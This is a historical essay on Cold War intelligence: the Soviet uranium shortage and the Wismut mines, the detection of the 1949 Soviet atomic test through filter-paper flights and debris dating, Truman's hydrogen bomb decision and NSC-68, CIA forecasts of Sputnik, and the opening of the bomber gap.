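The Soviets really were very short of uranium in 1945. In May, Kurchatov's laboratory had access to only seven tons of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000). Nearly all the known Soviet deposits were around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where the ore was poor and scattered. The government had reopened a mine at Taboshar, in what is now Tajikistan, and late in 1944 it handed the uranium mines to the secret police, who worked them with prisoners. Mellor reports that in the spring of 1945 the secret police counted 430 tons of available ore, which was so poor that it contained very little uranium.

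The Soviet uranium shortage first eased substantially with supplies from Germany. American bombers had wrecked the uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, to keep it from the Soviets, but a Soviet team still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there. Looking for more, the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin learned that a German company had stored uranium in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name. They searched nine without success before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery in the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the search teams had brought back 300 tons of uranium compounds in all.

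New mining followed, mostly in Czechoslovakia and Saxony. By 1946 the British knew that a ten-ton freight car of ore was leaving the Jáchymov area of Czechoslovakia for Riehl's factory every ten days. Wismut, the Soviet-owned company in Saxony, produced only 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946 but had about 200,000 employees by 1950 or 1951. According to the company's own history, the first Soviet bomb used uranium from the Ore Mountains, on the border between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Steury writes that the Soviets were also mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946, though Western analysts had no direct evidence of it.

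So Groves was right that the ore would be expensive, but wrong to expect the cost to hold Stalin back. The Americans also learned to use poor ore once they needed to. According to the Otago Daily Times' *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949), by December 1949 they had methods for using the Colorado Plateau's low-grade deposits and could have kept making bombs without imports from the Congo or Canada.

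### How much the shortage delayed the bomb

The uranium shortage held the Soviet project back most before the German uranium arrived. The first small reactor needed 46 tons, far more than Kurchatov had in May 1945, and the first production reactor needed another 150. Oleynikov concludes that the uranium seized in Germany was enough to start both, although Soviet engineers still had to turn it into pure metal. Mellor writes that lack of uranium stalled the bomb program in the first few years after the war, "but not for long". According to the museum's history of the Trust, the Soviets were mining enough for industrial production by 1948.

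Ore was not the only cause of delay. In *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, a review of a book by Kruglov, the Stanford historian David Holloway (2004) points to problems in starting up the production reactor and the enrichment plant. The Soviets would have had many of these problems even with unlimited Congolese ore.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the Trust caused. The Soviets were short of uranium before it existed, and Belgium might not have sold to them anyway. The Trust probably did more to make the Soviet bomb expensive than to delay it. The best available estimate of the delay scarcity could cause is Kurchatov's view, passed on by Khariton, that the uranium found in Germany saved a year. Without that uranium, the Soviets might have tested their bomb in about August 1950, close to the CIA's earliest date but almost three years before the date it thought most likely.

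## How was the 1949 test detected, and what did Truman do about it?

The Soviet government kept its test secret, but the Americans found out within days because the Air Force was flying planes over the North Pacific with filter paper to catch radioactive debris. It was making these flights even though official forecasts gave it little reason to expect a test yet.

### Building the detection system

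In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker, joined the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb program. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, still thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), an account by three Navy scientists who worked on the problem. Strauss wanted to know who was watching for a Soviet test. Nobody was, but James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Strauss warned him that if the armed services refused the job, the AEC would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots. Congress would then learn that nobody had been watching.

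General Hoyt Vandenberg, who then ran the CIA's predecessor, raised the matter before Strauss did, asking Groves in September 1946 about suitable instruments. According to Doyle Northrup and Donald Rock's *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966), Groves did not answer until the end of December, when he said that detection was practical but needed development. In June 1947 Hillenkoetter estimated that a working system would take two years. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, called that unacceptable, but the estimate proved about right.

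On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later the Army Air Forces became the independent US Air Force, which gave the work to a secret office called AFOAT-1. Eisenhower's order provided no money and set no priority.

Many scientists doubted that a distant nuclear test could be detected. An explosion shakes the ground, makes a noise and scatters radioactive debris, but in December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" about detecting any of these from far away. Oppenheimer expected the debris from an explosion high in the air to be too fine and too thinly spread to catch. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston company called Tracerlab, disagreed. In March 1948 he calculated that vaporized bomb material would condense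 into particles big enough to trap. American tests at Eniwetok in the Pacific that spring confirmed this. Thousands of miles away, the Air Force collected enough fission products to analyze, including tiny metal spheres.

AFOAT-1 still had to fight for its budget. It requested $30 million, but officials cut that to $12 million and then to $6 million. A Defense Department research committee, again under Oppenheimer, was willing to fund work on debris but not listening stations. The optimistic forecasts probably made it harder to get money. Northrup and Rock recount that one intelligence chief complained that the December 1947 estimate was so optimistic it would lull readers into a false sense of security.

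The dispute over AFOAT-1's budget was still unresolved when the Soviet Union tested its bomb. By 16 September 1949, the Pentagon's research board had approved cutting the budget below what AFOAT-1 had already committed, and had ordered it to stop new spending. AFOAT-1 had by then been analyzing debris from the test for two weeks, and the board's chairman agreed to reverse the order.

### The 112th alert

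On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather work, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Every three hours its crew put a fresh filter paper in a holder on the aircraft, without knowing why. Technicians in Alaska measured radioactivity of 85 counts per minute on one paper, which had spent three hours at 18,000 feet. The alert level was 50, but it had been 100 until 1 August. A month earlier this paper would not have set off an alert, though another from the same flight, measured at 153, would have.

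This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. It reached Washington on the Saturday evening of Labor Day weekend. As the staff plotted how quickly the radioactivity was fading, the samples looked more and more like fresh fission products. But a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing put the earliest possible Soviet test in 1951 and the most likely date in 1953. Northrup and Rock recall that the staff therefore found it hard to believe the samples were bomb debris.

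The Air Force sent up more planes to find out whether the first had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. By 16 September it had flown 92 special flights, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them with over 1,000 counts per minute. When the cloud left North America and headed for Britain, Truman let AFOAT-1 tell the British, who sent up their own planes and also found the debris. Burr notes that Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so without the American warning the British might have missed important evidence.

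The Navy was meanwhile collecting rain. In early 1948 its scientists had noticed that a radiation counter on their roof in Washington rose whenever it rained, because rain washes radioactive particles out of the air. They built 1,000-square-foot aluminum roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, that drained into tanks. They concentrated the particles using a method from the city waterworks, adding aluminum sulfate to make the suspended matter sink. The Navy asked for $80,000 to set up a network of these stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its flights. The Air Force objected that the method depended on rain falling in the right place. It rained at Kodiak from 6 September, and the samples there gave tens of thousands of counts per minute.

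### How debris gave a date and a design

Radioactive material in the air did not by itself prove that there had been a bomb, since a reactor accident could also release it. Chemists could tell the difference by working out when the atoms had formed. Fission produces many different isotopes, in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If two of them start in the ratio $R_0$ and have half-lives $h_1$ and $h_2$, their ratio after $t$ days is

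$$R(t) = R_0 \cdot 2^{-t\left(\frac{1}{h_1}-\frac{1}{h_2}\right)}$$

Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 one of about 64 days, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves every 16 days. A chemist who finds half the original ratio knows the atoms are 16 days old. A bomb forms all its isotopes in the same instant, so every pair of isotopes should give the same date, whereas different pairs from a reactor give different dates because it makes them over weeks or months.

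Tracerlab dissolved the filters at its Berkeley laboratory, separated out elements such as barium, cerium, molybdenum and zirconium, and calculated when each had formed. These dates, which its chemists called "radioactive birthdays", matched. Los Alamos independently analyzed a sample and also found fission products, probably no more than a month old.

It is less clear how precisely Tracerlab dated the test. Invention & Technology says it put the test at 00:00 GMT on 29 August, an hour from the actual time. But AFOAT-1's report of 19 September, which drew on Tracerlab's work, gave a range from 27 to 30 August. If Tracerlab named the hour, AFOAT-1 was probably right not to rely on it, because the samples could hardly have supported that precision.

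The debris was much less useful for locating the test. Meteorologists used wind records to trace the cloud back from where the planes had met it to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The scientists who reviewed the evidence for the government could only place the explosion over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a range that includes most of the Soviet Union. Analysts later re-examined records from the listening stations, which Oppenheimer's committee had thought a poor investment, and found weak signals at two of them. These signals pointed to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and a yield of about 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT.

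The debris also showed what kind of bomb it was. The samples contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Tracerlab needed a reference sample to work out how much uranium the bomb had held, so Los Alamos irradiated some uranium over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it that Monday. The comparison showed that the bomb contained a large amount of natural uranium. AFOAT-1 concluded that it had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, like the Nagasaki bomb. Navy chemists later separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, and its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

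The government kept the plutonium finding top secret for more than a dozen years. In October 1949, AEC commissioner Sumner Pike casually revealed it in an after-dinner speech with reporters in the room, but apparently none of them noticed.

### From disbelief to the announcement

When Hillenkoetter first reported the radioactivity to Truman on 9 September, he offered several explanations besides a bomb. A volcano in the islands north of Japan had erupted on 2 September. Gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, might have drifted out to sea and back, or there might have been an accident at a Soviet plant. His caution was reasonable after 111 false alarms and with only six days of evidence. John Manley, a senior AEC scientist, later said that by 14 September 95 percent of the experts were convinced it was a bomb.

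A panel led by Vannevar Bush that included Oppenheimer then reviewed the results from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. It agreed that a bomb similar to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico in 1945 would explain all the results. According to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia’s First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019), Truman received confirmation on 21 September. He announced the test two days later.

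Two accounts explain why Truman spoke when he did. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, writes that the White House wanted to announce the test before the Kremlin could boast about it. Northrup and Rock describe a meeting on 23 September at which someone suggested waiting a few days for more chemical analysis. Then Stephen Early, a White House veteran, took a telephone call and told the others that a rumor of the test was already out and would be public within an hour. Both accounts can be true, since Truman may already have wanted to speak first when the rumor made the announcement urgent.

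If the White House really expected the Soviets to boast about the test, it had misread their intentions. Stalin wanted secrecy because he did not want to give the Americans a reason to speed up their own program, and he did not know that they could detect a test. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Soviet news agency responded that the explosion was blasting for construction work. The agency added that the Soviet Union had known how to make an atomic bomb since 1947. Moscow soon learned how the Americans had detected the test. Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* names the source as Kim Philby, a Soviet spy at the British embassy in Washington.

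Without AFOAT-1, American analysts might have kept forecasting a first Soviet test in 1953 for some time after the Soviets carried it out. After September 1949, AFOAT-1 got the money for a full detection network.

### More bombs, and a much bigger one

The test astonished most American officials. Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists expected the Soviets to need four or five years to build a bomb. The Soviets took four years and six weeks. York thinks many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimates or never heard them.

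There was little argument about building more atomic bombs. Los Alamos proposed a six-day week and a larger staff. The AEC's divisions wanted more uranium ore and more plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium. The AEC's scientific advisers supported all this, and production of fissile material later rose substantially.

The dispute was over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In this thermonuclear weapon, an atomic bomb sets off the fusion of light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, but seven years of study had not produced a design that worked. After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller, who had long promoted the weapon, gained allies, including Strauss and Senator McMahon. In a paper for Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National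 Security Affairs*, the AEC wrote that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" while equally distinguished colleagues opposed it.

Supporters argued that the Soviets were bound to build the Super eventually, and that renouncing it would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon.

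The main case against building the Super came from the AEC's General Advisory Committee (1949), which met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. Its members gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, but they all opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six signed a statement that it should never be produced. They wrote that its power had no limit, so the only reason to have it was to destroy vast areas and the civilians who lived there. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, but tied an American renunciation to a pledge by other countries.

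The committee also considered what would happen if the Soviets went ahead anyway. The six replied that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could answer a hydrogen bomb attack with its stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test by physical means, which AFOAT-1 had shown to be possible the month before. The committee's advice therefore depended on ordinary atomic bombs being enough against an enemy with hydrogen bombs, not on the Soviets being slow or honest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unwilling to take that risk. A Defense Department memo in the State Department's records, written after the decision, expressed the same view, that it would be "disastrous" for the Russians to have even about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs first.

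Lilienthal and most of the other commissioners sided with the committee, but Truman did not. On 31 January 1950 he announced that he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The wording, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), made the decision sound routine. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, listed in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, he was also fairly cautious, telling the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department.

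The press took it as an order to build the bomb, and within weeks that was accurate. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

### NSC-68 and the estimates of Soviet power

On the same day in January, Truman told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine American objectives and war plans in light of the Soviet bomb. Their review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Paul Nitze of the State Department and others finished in April 1950. *NSC 68* predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union could seriously damage vital centers of the United States in a surprise attack. It also argued that two large atomic arsenals might not deter war, and could be an "incitement to war" if one side thought it could destroy the other's bombs on the ground.

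Nitze and his colleagues wanted more atomic weapons, and hydrogen bombs if these proved feasible. But they wrote that more bombs alone would not solve the problem, and also called for much larger air, ground and naval forces. They rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first, because American conventional forces were too weak to make it safe. They warned that if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first, Soviet pressure on the whole non-communist world would greatly increase.

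The Soviet test was not the only cause of all this. The communists had just won in China, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson said NSC-68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*. The paper settled nothing at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says it seemed likely to be discarded until events abroad revived it. The main event was North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Burr argues that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion, so the bomb may have contributed to that as well.

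By then, American estimates had begun to overstate Soviet striking power. In October 1949, weeks after the Soviets exploded their first bomb, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet TU-4 bombers, copies of the American B-29, could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return. Crews attacking targets further east would have to fly one-way missions. Burr writes that this judgment had little to do with the actual situation. The Air Force had worked out how far the planes could fly, but the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

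The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, from April 1950, was more careful. The CIA forecast 100 Soviet bombs sometime in 1953 and, with less confidence, 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. About 200 bombs, if they reached their targets, might knock the United States out of a war. But the CIA pointed out that nobody had yet made a realistic estimate of how many would get through, and it doubted that the TU-4 could get past an alert defense. It was also less alarmed than Nitze about Soviet intentions and found no firm basis for assuming that Moscow meant to start a war with a stronger United States. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented, and they disagreed with one another.

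### Was the hydrogen bomb decision prudent?

Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951. Radiation from an atomic bomb would compress a separate stage of fusion fuel, which could be as large as the designers liked. On 1 November 1952 the Americans tested the design at Eniwetok with a device called Mike, which yielded about 10 megatons, about 500 times the yield of the first Soviet bomb.

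The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953, only nine months after Mike. The test is weaker evidence that Truman acted prudently than it seems. The device yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of an ordinary fission bomb the Americans had tested the previous November. American scientists determined from the debris that it had a single stage, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel squeezed by high explosives. Teller had thought of a similar design years earlier, but the Americans regarded it as a dead end because it could not be scaled up like Mike. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, and it yielded a few megatons.

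The Soviets' early start is better evidence for prudence. According to sakharov.space, a website on the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a group under Igor Tamm began designing a hydrogen bomb in Moscow in June 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test and 19 months before Truman's announcement. An American renunciation might have slowed this work but would hardly have prevented it. Truman also had good reason to distrust any assurance that the Soviets would take a long time, because the 1949 test had just proved the last one wrong.

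York argues that restraint would have been safe. In his worst plausible case, the Americans renounce the Super, but the Soviets ignore this and test a two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they really did. American scientists would have known at once from the debris that the Soviet test of August 1953 was partly thermonuclear, and a crash program would have followed. Truman's order had led to the Mike test in 33 months, so the same pace would have produced an American Super in the spring of 1956. York thinks better computers and earlier experiments would probably have produced one sooner, perhaps as early as September 1955. A few months' difference would not have mattered much, since it takes years to turn a first test into a large stock of weapons.

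York thinks it more likely that the Soviets would have been slower without Mike, and supposes they would not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. This is the more speculative half of his argument. Mike proved to the Soviets that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to it. Invention & Technology says that Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich discovered the principle themselves in 1954. But George Cowan, an American expert on bomb debris, thought the Soviets had rushed the 1953 device together in response to Mike, which would mean each side was spurring the other on.

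York makes a good case that the United States could safely have waited, at least militarily. His case is weaker against Nitze's worry about what Moscow might demand during even a short Soviet lead. York thought waiting might also have stopped the race, if the delay had lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, were in power and could agree not to develop the weapon. He put the chance of that at well below even, but thought it worth a small risk.

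## Who was surprised by Sputnik?

Eight years after missing the first Soviet bomb, the CIA forecast the first Soviet satellite fairly well. The satellite was easier to forecast because the Soviets kept telling people what they were doing. In the summer of 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced plans to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a research program of nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of the warnings.

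### The forecasts

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a special assistant to the CIA's director, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was almost certainly feasible, and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to do it. Sputnik went up three years and ten days later. Bissell had wanted the United States to gain the prestige of going first, but by April 1955 he was complaining that the Pentagon's progress towards a decision was "little better than glacial".

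The agencies made their first formal forecast in a December 1955 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet missiles, which said the Soviets could orbit a satellite with few instruments by 1958. A month later, the CIA's scientific analysts concluded that a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets spared no expense, and in October 1956 they settled on early 1957. In the March 1957 NIE, the agencies estimated, without naming a month, that the Soviets could launch in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first.

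Some of these dates were too early. The Soviets' big rocket did not fly successfully until 21 August 1957, so they could not have launched a satellite at the start of that year. The analysts, who had badly underestimated Soviet progress on the bomb, slightly overestimated how soon the Soviets could launch a satellite.

The dates were also only estimates of capability. In a May 1958 review, the CIA described its pride in its estimate but admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Ryan and Keeley go further than the estimates when they write that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957. But a reader of the March NIE could easily have inferred this, since a country that could launch in 1957 and badly wanted to be first would probably launch that year.

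Tactical warning was much poorer. In April 1957 analysts saw signs of launch preparations but could not tell whether the Soviets were about to test an ICBM or launch a satellite. On 17 July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come "this September or October". Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later recalled that the colonel in charge of circulating reports like this one refused to send them to policymakers because he didn't believe anything the Soviets said. She bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would go up, and won.

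Even people at the same meeting disagreed about how close the launch was. At an IGY conference that opened in Washington on 30 September, a Soviet delegate used a phrase that could mean "on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite", according to *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, a chapter of NASA's history of the American satellite project. Richard Porter, an American rocket specialist, was convinced that a launch was imminent. The CIA's report from the conference gave the opposite impression, because a Soviet scientist had said that the satellite was still being tested. Porter learned of the launch that Friday from a *New York Times* reporter at a party in the Soviet embassy.

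### What Eisenhower knew

Ryan and Keeley conclude that the president was not surprised and that the CIA had succeeded. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian who was then curator of the International Spy Museum, was more skeptical. In *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), he told Code and Dagger that documents like the CIA's account are sometimes meant to protect the agency from blame. But he accepted that Eisenhower had known the information and understood why the Soviets had launched a satellite first.

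Records from that week mostly support the CIA. According to minutes of 10 October kept by the National Security Council (1957), CIA director Allen Dulles told Eisenhower and his senior officials that the launch had not come as a surprise. According to the minutes, he added that the agencies had expected the Soviets to be capable of it any time after November 1957, which would have made Sputnik a month early. That does not match the written estimates, so either Dulles or the note-taker probably got the date wrong.

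Eisenhower's own answer was vaguer. At a press conference on 9 October, a reporter asked whether he had known that a launch was imminent. "Not imminent," Eisenhower (1957) replied in *The President's News Conference*. He said people had been telling him for months that the Soviets were working on a satellite, but that he didn't know whether anyone had told him officially. Dulles had briefed the National Security Council on the Soviet satellite work in January. Eisenhower may have been protecting the CIA, or the briefing may not have made much of an impression. Ryan and Keeley overlook this exchange when they write that he mentioned no foreknowledge beyond the Soviets' presence at a 1954 conference.

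Sputnik's weight did surprise insiders. At 184 pounds, it was about eight times as heavy as the larger of the two satellites the Americans were preparing. Eisenhower told the council that a senior Soviet scientist had suggested someone had misplaced a decimal point, though nobody else at the meeting seemed to doubt the figure. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, conceded that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the government had believed. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik II, which weighed at least 1,120 pounds and carried a dog.

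### Why the Americans chose the slower rocket

In May 1955 American scientists approved a $9.7 million plan for about ten small satellites (U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year, *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting*, 1955). Two days later officials finished NSC 5520, a policy paper for the National Security Council. They wrote that the first country to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits", and that a Soviet first might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. In an attached memo Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to Eisenhower, called the satellite effort a race "that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower approved the satellite provided it did not materially delay other major defense programs.

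A committee under the engineer Homer Stewart then compared rockets. The Army offered its existing Redstone missile with clusters of small solid-fuel rockets on top. The Navy offered Vanguard, which was based on a research rocket called Viking. Two of Vanguard's stages were still under development, and it would not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's rocket. On 3 August 1955 the committee chose Vanguard by three votes to two, and two more members who knew little about missiles sided with the majority, according to Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch*.

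Vanguard could carry better instruments, and the Navy had a good plan for tracking the satellite by radio. Choosing Vanguard also left the Army's engineers free to work on missiles, which Eisenhower considered far more urgent.

Eisenhower also wanted to spy on the Soviet Union by photographing it from orbit, but it was unclear whether a country could lawfully object to a satellite passing overhead. If a harmless scientific satellite crossed dozens of countries and nobody protested, countries would find it harder to object to a spy satellite later. NSC 5520 therefore required that the United States do nothing to imply that it needed permission. A research rocket suited this plan better than a missile.

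Overflight probably mattered more to the decision to build a scientific satellite than to the choice of rocket. Quarles was one of the main advocates of overflight, yet on 16 August 1955 he nearly overturned the committee's choice by proposing that an Army rocket carry the Navy's satellite. The historian Walter McDougall speculated that the administration knowingly risked a Soviet first because that would also set a precedent for overflight. There is little evidence for this, although Quarles told the council on 10 October 1957 that the Soviets had been "very helpful", because Sputnik had flown over practically every country and none had complained.

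The Americans could still have launched the first satellite after choosing Vanguard. By 1956 the Army's engineers were convinced that their own rocket could put a small satellite into orbit. They were already firing a version of it, the Jupiter C, with sand instead of fuel in the top stage, to test how warheads survive re-entry. The Army asked twice to prepare a satellite launch as a backup, but the Defense Department refused both times. After a successful test in August 1957, General John Medaris, who ran the program, set aside his nine remaining rockets for what he called "other and more spectacular purposes".

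### Indifference, then uproar

The public took a few days to become alarmed. On the night of the launch, callers to the planetarium in New York mostly wanted to know how to track the satellite. A *Newsweek* correspondent in Boston reported "massive indifference", and another in Denver found people more interested in football and the flu. Within a week, NASA's historians write, the furor was almost universal. Politicians and the press contributed much to it. Senator Lyndon Johnson's subcommittee began an inquiry within hours, and members of both parties accused the administration of complacency and penny-pinching.

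People also had a real reason to worry, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was an ICBM. Many Americans who had ignored the Soviets' announcement of a successful ICBM test in August now took notice.

Eisenhower tried to calm Americans at his press conference. He said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". He denied that there had ever been a race. He was describing his policy honestly, but this was a poor answer to people who thought their country had just lost a race. He could not easily explain his calm, because it rested partly on secret U-2 spy plane photographs, which suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

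The White House then made things worse. Vanguard's director, John Hagen, had told Eisenhower that a test rocket due to fly in December would carry a four-pound satellite, and that getting it into orbit would be a bonus. On 9 October the president's press secretary announced the December launch. The announcement was accurate, but reporters took it as a promise that an American satellite would be in orbit by the end of the year.

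Thousands of people went to Cape Canaveral in Florida to watch. On 4 December the crew postponed the launch because of a frozen valve, high winds and exhaustion. At the next day's National Security Council meeting, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained that this had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". On 6 December the rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back and burst into flames. The satellite landed clear of the fire, still transmitting. Soviet delegates at the United Nations asked whether the Americans would like some of the technical aid that Moscow gave to backward nations.

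By then the Army was preparing its own launch. On the morning of 8 October, the day before he told reporters that there was no race, Eisenhower had ordered the Army to prepare a Redstone as a backup. The formal directive took another month to reach Medaris, who had started work without it. The Army put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958, and Vanguard followed on 17 March.

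### New agencies and more money

Eisenhower also changed how the government handled science. On 7 November 1957 he announced that James Killian, the president of MIT, would be his full-time science adviser. On 22 January 1958 he gave scientific satellites the same top priority as the main missile programs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. This reversed the policy he had defended the previous October.

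The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to take charge of advanced projects, including space projects, that the services had been fighting over. ARPA soon took on the military reconnaissance satellite, as Defense Secretary McElroy reported in *Letter from McElroy to Eisenhower*. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October. Congress gave NASA about $330 million for its first fiscal year, three times the $110 million approved for Vanguard.

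Many Americans also blamed their schools. The National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo* describes politicians and ordinary people demanding more money for science education as well as the military. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, authorized about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Sputnik also added to fears of a Soviet lead in missiles, which the Gaither report, a secret study for Eisenhower, addressed in November 1957.

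### Would a better warning have helped?

Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, told trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed". He thought policymakers might have acted if analysts had been able to give them more hard facts. Ryan and Keeley doubt it, and they are probably right. Eisenhower's advisers had warned him in writing that a Soviet first would hurt American prestige, but he gave the warning little weight. At the press conference, he acknowledged hearing this argument more than once but said it had not seemed a reason "to grow hysterical". Houghton suggests that Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture may have "ironically blinded him" to the public relations problem.

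Some reporters argued afterwards that Americans would have been less shocked if the government had published what it knew. NASA's historians are unsure, because the public had largely ignored earlier evidence of Soviet progress, much of it in the newspapers.

A backup launch by the Army would have been a better precaution. Hagen told Senate investigators that modifying the Jupiter C would not have saved much time and might have reduced the satellite's scientific value. But he was defending his own project, and Explorer 1 reached orbit 84 days after the Army received formal approval. The rockets already existed, so a backup in 1956 or early 1957 would probably have cost little.

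If the first satellite over Soviet territory had gone up on an American missile, Moscow might have protested, making the overflight precedent harder to establish. Eisenhower had reason to take that risk seriously, but Sputnik removed it. On 7 February 1958 Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, brought him a proposal for a satellite that would photograph the ground, circle the Earth three times and eject its film in a capsule, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958).

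## How did fear of falling behind produce the bomber gap and the missile gap?

Between 1955 and 1961, American intelligence twice forecast a large Soviet force able to bomb the United States, and neither force appeared on time. The first scare, over long-range bombers, began two years before Sputnik's launch. Sputnik did much to cause the second, over ICBMs. Both times, analysts had seen a real Soviet weapon, worked out how many the Soviets could build, and came to treat that number as a fair estimate of how many they would build.

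### Ten bombers or twenty-eight

The Bison, a Soviet four-engine jet bomber that looked like a rival to the American B-52, first appeared in public in Moscow in 1954. American analysts had expected the Soviets to work up to such a plane in stages, as the Americans had. That year they forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. On 13 July 1955, at Moscow's Aviation Day, American air attachés watched one formation of Bisons after another fly past.

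According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, there were only about ten planes, probably every Bison then built. They flew around the reviewing stand in different formations and looked like at least 20. An air force normally has many of its planes out of action at any time, so analysts assumed that up to twice as many existed as had flown:

$$N = \frac{n}{s} = \frac{20}{0.5} = 40$$

The estimated size of the Soviet bomber fleet was $n/s$, where $n$ is the number of planes seen and $s$ is the share of the fleet fit to fly. Both inputs were wrong by a factor of two. The observers had counted each of the ten bombers twice, and the estimate assumed that only half the fleet could fly, when the Soviets had apparently made a special effort to get all of it into the air. The resulting estimate was 40 bombers.

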